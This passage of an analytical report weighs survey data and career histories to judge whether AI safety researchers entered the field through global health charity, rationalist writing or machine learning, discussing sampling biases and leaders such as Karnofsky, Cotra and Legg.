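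Memory may also distort the answers. In discussing another question, Open Philanthropy warns that respondents may want to appear to have always been sympathetic to these ideas, or may remember their old beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were. If so, someone who has worked on AI for years may underrate how much they once cared about malaria charities. This would make global health look less important than it was, though nobody knows by how much.

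The survey also covers only people who stayed in the field. Rationalist organisations and writings drew negative reactions more often than the others did, although some had a large positive effect overall. Some people may have read LessWrong, disliked it and gone into another field. The survey would miss them, as it would miss people who read GiveWell, gave to its charities and never took an interest in AI.

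### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at research, policy and field-building organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. One question asked them to list, without prompts, the four most important influences on their current career path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results, which Bergal's team sorted into categories by hand. The table shows the main categories and the route each suggests.

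| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share | Route it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | Unclear: depends on the group and the year |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | Unclear: depends on the year |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% | Unclear: they cover several causes |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | Rationalist |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% | Unclear: global health in some books, the far future in others |
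| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% | Rationalist |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% | Global health, or animal welfare |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% | Unclear: a funder and employer |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% | Existential risk |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% | Probably existential risk |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% | Rationalist |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% | AI safety itself |
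| MATS | 6 | 2% | AI safety itself |

Adding up the rows for each route can count the same person more than once, because each person could name up to four influences. Someone who listed a university group, 80,000 Hours, a conference and Yudkowsky would appear in all four of the largest rows. Some rows also include others. The Lightcone total, for example, includes the twelve people who named LessWrong.

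Between 37 and 61 respondents (11% to 19%) named at least one of Yudkowsky, Lightcone and Alexander, all clearly rationalist influences. The minimum is 37 because that many people named Yudkowsky. The total would reach 61 only if nobody named more than one of the three.

The row most clearly about global health is Singer's, at 4%. If we add everyone who named MacAskill and assume that no one named both, the total is 31 people, or 9%. That is a generous count for global health, since some of these people must have been influenced by MacAskill's writing about future generations. It is still below the lowest figure for the rationalist influences, so the rationalist route did better among the rows with a fairly clear subject.

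But the two largest rows, university groups and 80,000 Hours, could reverse that. Between 82 and 148 people (25 to 45% of the sample) named one or both. Either answer could come from someone who started with global health or from someone who was only ever interested in AI. If a third of those who named a university group had started with global health, that would add 27 people, nearly twice as many as named Singer.

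The two surveys also cover different periods in these organisations' histories. Rose thinks most of the effects recorded in 2020 happened between 2015 and 2018. Bergal says the 2023 results mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, and warns against using them as a guide to what works now. By the later period, 80,000 Hours had put AI first for several years, so a respondent's naming it in 2023 is weaker evidence that they started in global health than the same answer in 2020.

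### How the funder's choices tilt the results

Bergal reports that 60% of the 2023 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding, and she uses this as evidence that field-building works. She also says that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that respondents may have had the team's grantees in mind because they knew who was asking. Her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

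Open Philanthropy's jump of more than ten places on the prompted measures in 2020 suggests the second worry is serious. The 2023 question was unprompted, which should help, but someone surveyed by a major funder of student groups may well think of their student group first.

The way Bergal's team found people is probably a bigger problem. A field-building organisation can pass on the names of people it has trained, but not of those who entered the field without it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the 2023 respondents accurately represent two thirds of the field, and that the other third came straight from machine-learning jobs without any of these influences. Across the whole field, the share naming a university group would fall from 25% to about 17%. The share naming Yudkowsky would fall from 11% to between 7 and 8%, and the share naming Singer from 4% to just under 3%.

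In this example, Yudkowsky's readers would still outnumber Singer's by more than two to one. Comparisons between sources inside the network are therefore safer than estimates of each source's share of the field, provided that Open Philanthropy was about equally likely to find people from each source. It may not have been, because it was looking for people who worked on catastrophic risks and had often funded them through the same organisations. Someone who came from a poverty charity and kept mostly to old friends would have been easier to miss than a regular at rationalist events in Berkeley.

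### Why GiveWell is missing from the 2023 list

Neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can has a row in the 2023 results. The smallest published rows have five mentions each. If the list includes every organisation with at least five, then at most four of the 329 respondents, or about 1%, named GiveWell.

That is fairly strong evidence that few people in this sample saw GiveWell as one of the four main influences on their current careers, and critics of the global health account can reasonably cite it. If GiveWell had been the direct reason a fifth of these people worked on catastrophic risks, it would probably have appeared.

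It is much weaker evidence about where people started. Someone might find GiveWell at seventeen, join an effective altruism group at university because of it, go to a conference, read *The Precipice* and get career advice from 80,000 Hours. The last four steps would fill all four places, leaving out GiveWell. Aric Floyd's account has much the same pattern. The question favours whatever came shortly before the career change, and GiveWell's contribution would usually have come earlier.

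The list also has no row for a machine-learning course, a doctoral supervisor or a university computer science department, although technical training was clearly important to the careers of people employed by AI companies. Respondents may have taken it for granted, described it in too many different ways to form a category, or thought that a funder of field-building wanted to hear about something else. GiveWell is easier to name than "studying computer science", so its absence is stronger evidence that it mattered little, but the same caution applies.

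The 25 main published rows contain 426 mentions. If every respondent used all four places, they gave 1,316 answers, so about two thirds of the answers are not in those rows. These include personal answers such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity", and some could describe a commitment to fighting poverty without naming an organisation.

Some people move from global health work into AI safety. A commenter on Bergal's post knows two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now work on risks from advanced AI. Another commenter had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Neither commenter says how common such moves are, and a career in public health isn't the same as an interest in GiveWell. But a survey limited to respondents' four largest influences could easily miss these moves.

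### AE Studio's comparison of researchers and other effective altruists

In 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the kinds of people in each group, which is only indirect evidence of how they got there.

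The two groups were noticeably different:

| | Alignment researchers | Other effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men to women | About 9 to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Age of the majority | Under 30 | Over 30 |
| Compassion as a moral value | High | Significantly higher |
| Liberty as a moral value | Significantly higher | Lower |

Compassion here means empathy, fairness and care for vulnerable people. Liberty means personal freedom and resistance to government control. Both groups scored high on compassion, so the difference is one of degree.

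These results fit the view that alignment research drew on a different population from global health charity. The two groups should look more alike if alignment researchers were effective altruists who had changed causes at random. In the free responses, alignment researchers also described their colleagues as having more technical backgrounds and more practical involvement with AI than typical effective altruists or rationalists.

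AE Studio's results could also reflect how it chose its groups. It left technical alignment researchers out of its effective altruist group, so it was partly comparing people who had moved into alignment with those who had stayed behind. The movement's programmers and mathematicians might have moved into AI while its public health and animal welfare workers stayed put. The groups would then differ in much the way AE Studio found, even if every alignment researcher had started out giving to malaria charities.

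The sex ratio illustrates this. A commenter from MATS estimated that men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and about 60% in mathematics. A field that recruits from the first two fields will be mostly male, whether it finds its recruits through LessWrong or GiveWell. But nine to one is more lopsided than any of these estimates, so the technical nature of the work probably explains only part of the imbalance.

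According to the same commenter, MATS had about 4 male scholars for every female scholar in its winter 2023–24 programme, but 12 male mentors for every female mentor. Among applicants, the ratio fell from 4.6 men per woman that winter to 2.6 for the following summer. AE Studio's figure is best read as describing researchers active in early 2024, and may already have been out of date for people entering the field that year.

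Many respondents in the effective altruist group had evidently heard the case for prioritizing AI and kept their old priorities, which counts against the idea that people who come for global health will eventually move to AI. On average, the group rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected others in the movement to rate AI risk higher. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement's shift towards longtermism had been good. But because the sample excludes people who went into technical alignment, it can't show what proportion of global health supporters moved to AI.

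Readers raised two main objections to the sample. One reader had started the questionnaire but given up because it was long and some of the questions were uninteresting. They suspected that busy, senior researchers had done the same, especially as few of them would have known AE Studio, and that the respondents were more junior than "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment group had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, among others, and 18% helped lead an alignment organisation.

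That only partly answers the objection, because a single OpenAI employee is enough to put OpenAI on the list, and the organisations people led could have been very small. AE Studio defined eligible researchers as those with current grant funding and promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. Its list of donations accounts for only 93 people in the alignment group. The others may have been ineligible or may not have chosen a charity. AE Studio says that stricter exclusions did not change its main results.

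The other objection was that the groups overlap, since many alignment researchers are also effective altruists. Someone who belonged to both had to choose which questionnaire to fill in. AE Studio showed that the two samples reported very different levels of involvement in alignment, so the survey did separate people by their work, though not by where they had come from. For example, a former Giving What We Can organiser who now studied neural networks would belong in the alignment group.

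The recruitment method is a more serious limitation than either of these for studying routes into the field. AE Studio found almost everyone by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers who read neither site would rarely have seen the survey, and they are the most likely to have entered through machine learning. The donation may have skewed the sample further by giving people who care about charity an extra reason to answer. The alignment group was still less progressive and more male than the other effective altruists, so the recruitment probably did not cause these differences. The true gap between alignment researchers in general and effective altruists could well be larger.

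### Interviews

An interviewer can ask what a questionnaire leaves out, such as what a university group was discussing when someone joined it. But the interviews published so far, such as Bergal's nine hand-picked accounts, cover few people, and the interviewers mostly approached people who already accepted the field's main concern.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on loose, semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts. It states that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and that it is a personal interpretation rather than a systematic survey. The write-up usually followed an interview by one to four months, and in one case by a year, so some of the experts may have changed their minds in the meantime.

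Choosing people on that basis excludes an engineer who works on robustness or misuse and thinks talk of extinction is overblown. Such a person is more likely than most to have come from ordinary machine learning. Ahmed and her colleagues reached some computer science professors from outside the community, but neither their study nor any of these surveys provides a count of such people.

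## Using effective altruism surveys to find moves from global health to AI

If people came to AI safety from global health charity, many effective altruists should have started out caring mainly about poverty and later come to care more about AI. The best place to look for them is the EA Survey, an open questionnaire for people who consider themselves part of the movement. Volunteers ran the first one in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities later took it over. It is much larger than the surveys of people in AI safety, with 813 usable respondents in 2014 and about 3,000 in 2022.

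The EA Survey can show how people found the movement and which causes they favour, but not who works in AI safety. In 2024, about 35% of the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes called AI risk a top priority, or about 650 people. That is more than half of McAleese's estimate for the entire field, but people can rate AI risk a top priority without ever working on it. The survey also leaves out researchers with no tie to effective altruism.

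Respondents also select themselves. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists to sample from, so the organisers share the survey link as widely as they can. In 2024, direct emails brought in 29.4% of respondents, 80,000 Hours 18.5%, and Astral Codex Ten (the successor to Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex) 14.6%. If different sites share the link from one survey to the next, the results can change even when the movement hasn't.

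### How people found the movement

In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, LessWrong was the most common place where respondents had first heard of effective altruism. Of the 813 respondents, 255 (31.4%) named it. Later comparisons give the figure as 39.1%, which is the same 255 people as a share of the 653 who chose a source from the list.

Four of the other listed sources belong fairly clearly to global health. Giving What We Can introduced 82 people, GiveWell 39, Peter Singer's TED talk 37, and Singer's anti-poverty organisation The Life You Can Save 32. Together they introduced 190 of the 653 people, or 29%. LessWrong still introduced more, but its lead over the four combined was much smaller than its lead over any one of them.

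Even that lead may come from how Hurford and colleagues shared the survey. They posted it on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or The Life You Can Save, and they warn that they may have oversampled LessWrong's readers. They attribute 288 of the 813 respondents to the LessWrong link. If they had spread the links more evenly, the global health sources might well have led.

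By 2024, the share naming LessWrong had fallen to 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women. Some of the fall since 2014 probably reflects the unusual first sample. The LessWrong figure also understates the role of rationalist writing, because 8.4% of respondents had first heard of the movement from Astral Codex Ten. Together, the two sources account for 17.6% of men and 7% of women. But Astral Codex Ten's share drops to 4.6% without the people it referred to the survey.

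The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours rose from 5% in 2014 to 15.8% in 2024, when it was 24.6% among the newest members. Rethink Priorities checked whether survey links shared by 80,000 Hours had inflated its results by excluding everyone it had referred to the survey. The share who first heard of the movement there fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who said it was important in getting them involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. The growth is therefore mostly real, but it does little to distinguish the routes into AI safety, because 80,000 Hours put AI first for most of those years.

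Books and articles introduced 12.7% of the 2024 respondents to effective altruism, and 220 of those people gave details. About 35% of the 220 mentioned Singer and 19% mentioned MacAskill, while fewer than 4% mentioned Yudkowsky. The most common book was *Doing Good Better*, followed by Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. Both books discuss global poverty at length, so among people who found the movement through reading, global health was a much more common route than rationalist writing.

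GiveWell introduces few people to effective altruism directly, but 34.2% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it had been important in getting them involved, behind only 80,000 Hours and personal contacts. The proportion was similar in 2014, at 267 of 813. By contrast, in the 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, at most about 1% seem to have named GiveWell among their four main influences. The EA Survey let people tick as many factors as they liked, and it asked about joining effective altruism, not about choosing a career.

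GiveWell was also more important to people who joined earlier. It accounts for about 15% of all the factors chosen by the earliest cohorts to get involved, but only 5.3% of those chosen by the newest. These figures are shares of all choices, so they are lower than the 34.2% of respondents who chose GiveWell. Respondents chose 3.73 factors on average, which makes 34.2% of respondents equivalent to about 9% of choices. If GiveWell did lead people towards AI safety, it probably did so mainly among those who joined in the movement's early years.

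### Which causes members favour

Global poverty was clearly the highest-rated cause in 2015. Its average rating has fallen since, while that of AI risk has risen, and the two were level by 2024, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary that Rethink Priorities published in February 2026. About 70% of respondents rated each as a top or near-top priority, with 35% rating AI risk a top priority and 30% rating global poverty one. Animal welfare was the only other cause whose rating had risen steadily since Rethink Priorities and its predecessors began asking.

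So AI gained support without driving global health out of favour. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found that 26% of the 2022 respondents gave their highest rating both to a longtermist cause, such as AI risk, and to a near-term one, such as global poverty. A person in that group may have taken up AI without giving up an earlier cause.

Which cause appears most popular also depends on how the question groups them. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, written mainly by Neil Dullaghan, reports that global poverty was the most popular single cause that year. But when respondents had to choose one of five broad areas, the most common choice, at 41%, was the long-term future, which combined AI with pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks.

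Highly engaged members favour AI much more than casual ones do. Rethink Priorities counts people as highly engaged if, for example, they have attended an EA Global conference, help to run a group or work at an organisation aligned with the movement. In 2022, 47% of them gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% gave it only to near-term ones. The less engaged leaned slightly the other way, at 26% and 31%. The gap was still there in 2024, when Rethink Priorities asked how the movement should divide its resources:

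| Share of resources for | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Anyone who works in AI safety and takes part in effective altruism is likely to be in the highly engaged group, so the overall averages probably understate support for AI among the people most relevant here. The same gap had come up in a debate over surveys of the movement's leaders, which critics called unrepresentative because the leaders cared more about the far future than other members did. Todd (2020) defended those surveys in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*.

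A commenter on the 2020 results described people who had lost interest in the movement partly because it was replacing concrete help with what they saw as motivated speculation. In a survey, such people would appear as less engaged supporters of global health, if they answered at all. The results therefore don't by themselves show that people who arrive for global health are gradually persuaded about AI as they become more involved.

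### How the same averages can hide different histories

Average ratings can change because members change their minds (conversion) or because the membership changes (turnover). Moss and Schmiess (2021) write in *EA Survey 2020* that the trend they found could be due to turnover, with supporters of near-term causes dropping out and longtermists joining.

Suppose a movement has 100 members, of whom 60 favour global health and 40 favour AI, and each member rates their favourite cause 5 and the other 3. Global health averages 4.2 and AI averages 3.8. A few years later, the averages have swapped. That could happen because 20 supporters of global health change their minds, or because 20 of them leave and 20 newcomers who already favour AI replace them.

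| | At the start | After conversion | After turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members favouring global health | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Members favouring AI | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Average rating of global health | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Average rating of AI | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| People who moved from global health to AI | – | 20 | 0 |
| Global health supporters who left | – | 0 | 20 |

Nobody could tell from the averages alone whether 20 people had moved from global health to AI or none had. Any mixture, such as 10 converts and 10 replacements, would give the same averages. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to follow the same people over time or ask them what they used to think.

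### The same 184 people, two years apart

Hurford and Barnett (2017) did follow the same people. In *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, they matched 184 respondents who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. Converting their percentages back into people gives these changes:

| Rating | People who raised the cause to it | People who lowered the cause from it | Net change |
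|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| Poverty as a top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| AI as the top priority | 24 | 13 | +11 |
| Poverty as the top priority | 11 | 35 | −24 |

Turnover can't explain these changes, because they are changes in the same people's answers. More people moved AI into the top two ratings than out of them, by far too wide a margin to be chance. The fall in poverty's ratings is much less certain. Of the 26 people who moved it across that line, 17 moved it out of the top two ratings and 9 moved it in, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Many people stopped rating poverty as the single top priority, but most of them still rated it near the top.

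The table also shows that at most 24 of the 184 people, or 13%, can have replaced poverty with AI as their top priority, because only 24 made AI their top priority. The real number is probably lower, since some of the 24 must have come from other causes. Of the 36 who raised AI into the top two ratings, at least 19 did not drop poverty from them, though some of these people may never have rated poverty that highly.

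The panel covers only two years, so more of the 184 may have moved before 2015 or after 2017. But people who answer a long questionnaire twice are likely to be more committed than average, and anyone who left in 2016 because they disliked the movement's growing interest in AI would be missing. The panel therefore shows that some members changed their minds, but not how many others left.

### Asking people whether they changed cause

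In 2019, Rethink Priorities asked respondents whether they had favoured a different cause when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said yes. Among the 784 who specified their earlier cause, 57% named global poverty and 11% named climate change. About 447 people, or 23% of everyone who answered, had therefore moved away from global poverty.

Rethink Priorities looked at 572 people who had changed cause and now had a single top priority, and compared their earlier causes with their current ratings. AI was the most common destination for those who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, as Dullaghan confirmed to a reader, but it was "by no means the majority". The rest had moved to many other causes.

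If fewer than half of the 447 moved to AI, the rough upper limit is 223 people, or under 12% of those who answered the question. This agrees fairly well with the matched panel's limit of 13%, though the two measure different periods. Global health did lose members to AI, but most respondents in 2019 had never changed cause.

For the dispute about AI safety, it is more useful to ask where the people who now favour AI began. The nearest available group is the 41% who chose the long-term future in 2019, of whom 55% had changed cause since joining. Among all the people who changed cause, 57% had begun with global poverty. If the same is true of this group, about 31% of the long-term future's supporters began there. The share could be somewhat higher, because people who moved to the long-term future are unlikely to have started in it, but it can't exceed the 55% who changed cause.

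This estimate covers effective altruists who cared most about the far future in 2019, some of whom were thinking of pandemics or nuclear war. Probably most of them worked on none of these problems. Still, the estimate counts against both of the simpler accounts. Gleiberman's account of recruits led from poverty to AI fits perhaps three in ten of these people, which is a large share, but nearly half seem to have wanted to work on the far future, or something very close to it, when they arrived.

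The question doesn't cover what people cared about before they joined the movement. Someone might have given to GiveWell's charities for years, become worried about AI through LessWrong, and only then joined. They would truthfully answer that their cause had not changed. Someone else might have read Yudkowsky as a teenager, later joined a student group to raise money for malaria nets, and then gone back to AI. The survey would record a move from global poverty to AI, although the interest in AI came first. People may also misremember what they used to care about.

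How people got involved in effective altruism still predicted which causes they favoured in 2019. Rethink Priorities estimated that people who had become involved through Giving What We Can were 10 percentage points more likely than others to choose global poverty, after controlling for factors such as gender and engagement. For The Life You Can Save, the difference was 16 points. LessWrong members were about 20 points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. If most people who came in through the poverty organisations had soon moved to AI, these differences should have been smaller. But the model explains only about 15% of the variation in people's choices, so it predicts any one person's choice poorly.

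### Evidence that people left and others took their place

Conversion was real, then, but newcomers were also arriving with different views. In 2015, every cohort favoured near-term causes on average, however long its members had been involved. Between 2018 and 2020, people in their first year were far more sympathetic to longtermist causes than newcomers had been in 2015, so they could raise the average for AI without changing their minds inside the movement.

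Hurford and Barnett found that newcomers in the 2015 survey were less keen on global poverty work than longer-standing members, whereas in 2017 they were keener. The 2017 result could mean that people join in favour of poverty work and cool on it over time, or newcomers in the 2017 survey may have been keener on it from the start than those in the 2015 survey. Comparing old and new members at a single date can't separate the effect of time in the movement from differences between the people who joined at different times.

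There is also evidence of people leaving effective altruism, although those who have left seldom fill in the survey. In 2019, differing cause preferences were the second most common reason respondents gave for a decline in their interest over the past year. Moss, replying to the commenter who had described people losing interest, also pointed to data suggesting that supporters of longtermism were more satisfied with the community. In a 2023 supplement to the survey, almost a third of respondents thought they would probably not have joined a movement that did little about their preferred cause.

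Moss noticed a possible sign in the 2020 data that people were leaving the movement. Among the most engaged respondents, those who had been in the movement longer were visibly less favourable to near-term causes. Supporters of global health dropping out would produce roughly this pattern, but Moss thought it odd that it appeared only among the most engaged. People who stayed but switched causes could also produce it. In 2019, highly engaged people were more likely to say they had changed cause, by a factor of about 1.9 in a simple statistical model.

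Moss suggested a way to estimate conversion and departure together. A researcher would estimate how many supporters of near-term causes should have converted by a given year, then check whether later surveys contain fewer such supporters than conversion alone would leave. Suppose that 100 people joined in 2015, 80 favouring global health and 20 favouring AI, and that a quarter of the 80 later switched to AI. If nobody left, the group would have 60 supporters of global health and 40 of AI. If a later survey found the group evenly divided, and all the AI supporters had stayed, then 20 of those 60 global health supporters must have left.

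The real calculation would be harder because Rethink Priorities only began asking about engagement in 2019, which left Moss and Schmiess with just two years of data on it. People can also stop taking the survey without leaving the movement. A doctor who stops reading the forum but keeps giving a tenth of their salary to malaria charities would look the same in the data as someone who had quit.

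## Tracing the careers of founders and research leaders

The EA Survey can count people who changed cause, but a dated career history can show whether someone was already worried about AI when they took up global health. A few histories can't show what proportion of researchers followed each path, though, and anyone can pick the ones that suit their view. People who credit global health with staffing the field can cite Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, while those who doubt it can cite Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who was predicting human-level AI years before GiveWell existed.

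A researcher can avoid this by choosing whose careers to trace before reading about any of them, using a rule unrelated to how people entered the field. Everyone chosen then stays in the results, even if the researcher finds nothing useful about them.

### Three lists of leaders

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has six authors: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Seven people are usually listed as Anthropic's founders: Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Olah.

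The third list, the heads of leading safety organisations and laboratory safety teams, depends on judgement. The table below includes ten people who founded, lead or have led organisations or teams that appear in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. They are among the better-known names, so the list probably favours people with a public history in the older communities. It also leaves out OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which has the largest technical staff in McAleese's count.

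A stricter rule would be to select the ten largest technical teams in that count. This would keep Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, MATS and Apollo Research, and replace the other five with the AI Security Institute, Apart Research, Goodfire, Stanford's Center for AI Safety and Constellation. Goodfire is a company and the Stanford centre is part of a university, so this list might well include more people from ordinary machine learning.

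The three lists contain 20 different people, with Dario Amodei, Olah and Christiano each appearing twice. The table codes them for the global health route, using the same four tests as the table of nine early careers. Ryan Kidd and Marius Hobbhahn were among those nine and keep their codes. For everyone else, institutional descent requires a personal tie, such as a job or an advisory role. "Unknown" means no clear statement by or about the person settled the question. A longer search through podcasts and personal websites would probably settle some of these cases.

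| Person | List | First contact | Decisive influence | Earlier work or donations | Institutional descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Paper, Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: early GiveWell supporter, Giving What We Can pledge | Yes: advised Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Paper, heads | Probably not: LessWrong | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: advised Open Philanthropy |
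| Jacob Steinhardt | Paper | Probably not: LessWrong | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Heads | No: a book by Ray Kurzweil | No: the same book | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Heads | No: *Superintelligence* | No: early contacts, personal grants, MATS | None mentioned | Yes: grant from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Ryan Kidd, MATS | Heads | No: Harry Potter story, LessWrong | Possibly: Queensland effective altruism group | None mentioned | Indirectly: MATS |
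| Chris Olah | Paper, Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| John Schulman, Dan Mané | Paper | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nate Soares (MIRI), Stuart Russell (Center for Human-Compatible AI), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Jan Leike (Anthropic), Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Beth Barnes (METR) | Heads | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
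| Clear cases | | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Unknown | | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Only five of the 20 leaders have a usable record of first contact, and none of those five seems to have come through global health. Any number of the other 15 could have. The share of leaders who first came through global health is therefore between 0 and 75%, too wide a range to support a confident account of where the field's leaders came from.

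Published career details show a wide range of backgrounds among founders and research leaders. Leike took a doctorate in machine learning, then spent six months at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind. Kokotajlo studied philosophy. Shlegeris once introduced himself to forum readers as doing research and outreach at MIRI. Daniela Amodei studied English literature and began her career in politics, as an interviewer recalled in The Transcript Desk's *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. At Stanford GSB (2026) she said she would choose literature again. None of these details explains why any of them started to care about AI safety. A degree may even be a result of that interest, since Hobbhahn took his doctorate in order to work on safety.

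### Karnofsky, Cotra and Ord

The three people most often cited as examples of the global health route are not on any of the lists, so they can't inform the count. Their careers do show what moving from work on global poverty to work on AI involved.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, explained why he had come to take AI risk seriously. According to a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year GiveWell began, from people he associated with Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of. Two of them, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good.

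Karnofsky found the subject fascinating and accepted that a very powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He took the lack of expert support as a sign that there were strong counterarguments he didn't know about. He also thought MIRI's staff overestimated their own abilities, partly because they seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else.

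A conversation from the time, published by GiveWell (2011), supports his account. In it, Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research output, and that he thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place. The following year Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute.

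Karnofsky began to change his mind after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no worked-out objection to MIRI's worries, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. By early 2015, after a conference on the subject, Karnofsky thought the risk was real.

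The four tests give different results for him. He clearly passes on earlier work and institutional descent, but his first contact was with the rationalists, and he describes learning what AI researchers did and didn't think as the most important change. GiveWell's way of working may even have slowed his turn to AI. It looked for charities that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable", and Open Philanthropy's document links his growing interest in AI to a growing willingness to back risky, long-term projects. But running GiveWell also meant that people kept asking him whether they should donate to MIRI, so the question kept coming up.

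Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had already worked on AI risk for about a decade, so the job is poor evidence for any route into AI safety.

Ajeya Cotra's career fits the global health account much better. According to the biography in Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022), she discovered effective altruism in high school through Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, soon became a great fan of GiveWell, and later co-founded a student group at Berkeley. She told 80,000 Hours that she was 13 when she fell "headfirst" into the movement. She joined GiveWell after graduating in 2016, largely because it had thought more deeply than anyone else about which charities were best.

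Cotra was drawn to GiveWell partly by its honesty. She liked that it published a page of its own mistakes and refused to offer donation matching, which she considers misleading because the large donor would usually have given the money anyway. She then spent years at Open Philanthropy researching when transformative AI might arrive and how it might take over. She credits Karnofsky with driving much of that work, and thinks the organisation would probably not have studied these questions so deeply under different leadership. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* notes that she had moved to METR by the time the interview came out.

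Cotra passes every test except perhaps decisive influence, which depends on whether we credit GiveWell or Karnofsky's later interest in AI. But she doesn't say when she first became worried about AI. If it was at 16, because of something she read online, the job at GiveWell gave her a place to work but did not change her direction.

She also says that if she had graduated in 2022, she would probably have gone to MATS and then tried to join an AI safety group. She is imagining a later graduation date, not a life without Singer's writing, so the remark doesn't show that she never needed GiveWell. Someone who had spent nine years in effective altruism by 2022 would have heard a great deal about AI safety, and without that background might never have heard of MATS.

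Toby Ord is a weaker example of someone moving from global poverty to existential risk than his reputation suggests. He was already at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, so his career doesn't show that the interest in existential risk behind *The Precipice* came out of his work on poverty. Nor does it prove that Ord was worried about AI at the time, because Bostrom has written about many subjects.

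### People who were thinking about AI before GiveWell

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, according to McAleese, seven years before GiveWell was founded. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* reports that he never attended college, and that the interviewer had wrongly assumed he was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer who popularised the idea of a coming singularity. So he didn't come from a university AI department or from charity, and he can't really have come through the rationalist route either, since it started with him.

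Legg, by contrast, started with Kurzweil's writing. He told TIME that he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this seriously enough to go back to university, starting a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman and went on to lead its technical safety team for artificial general intelligence.

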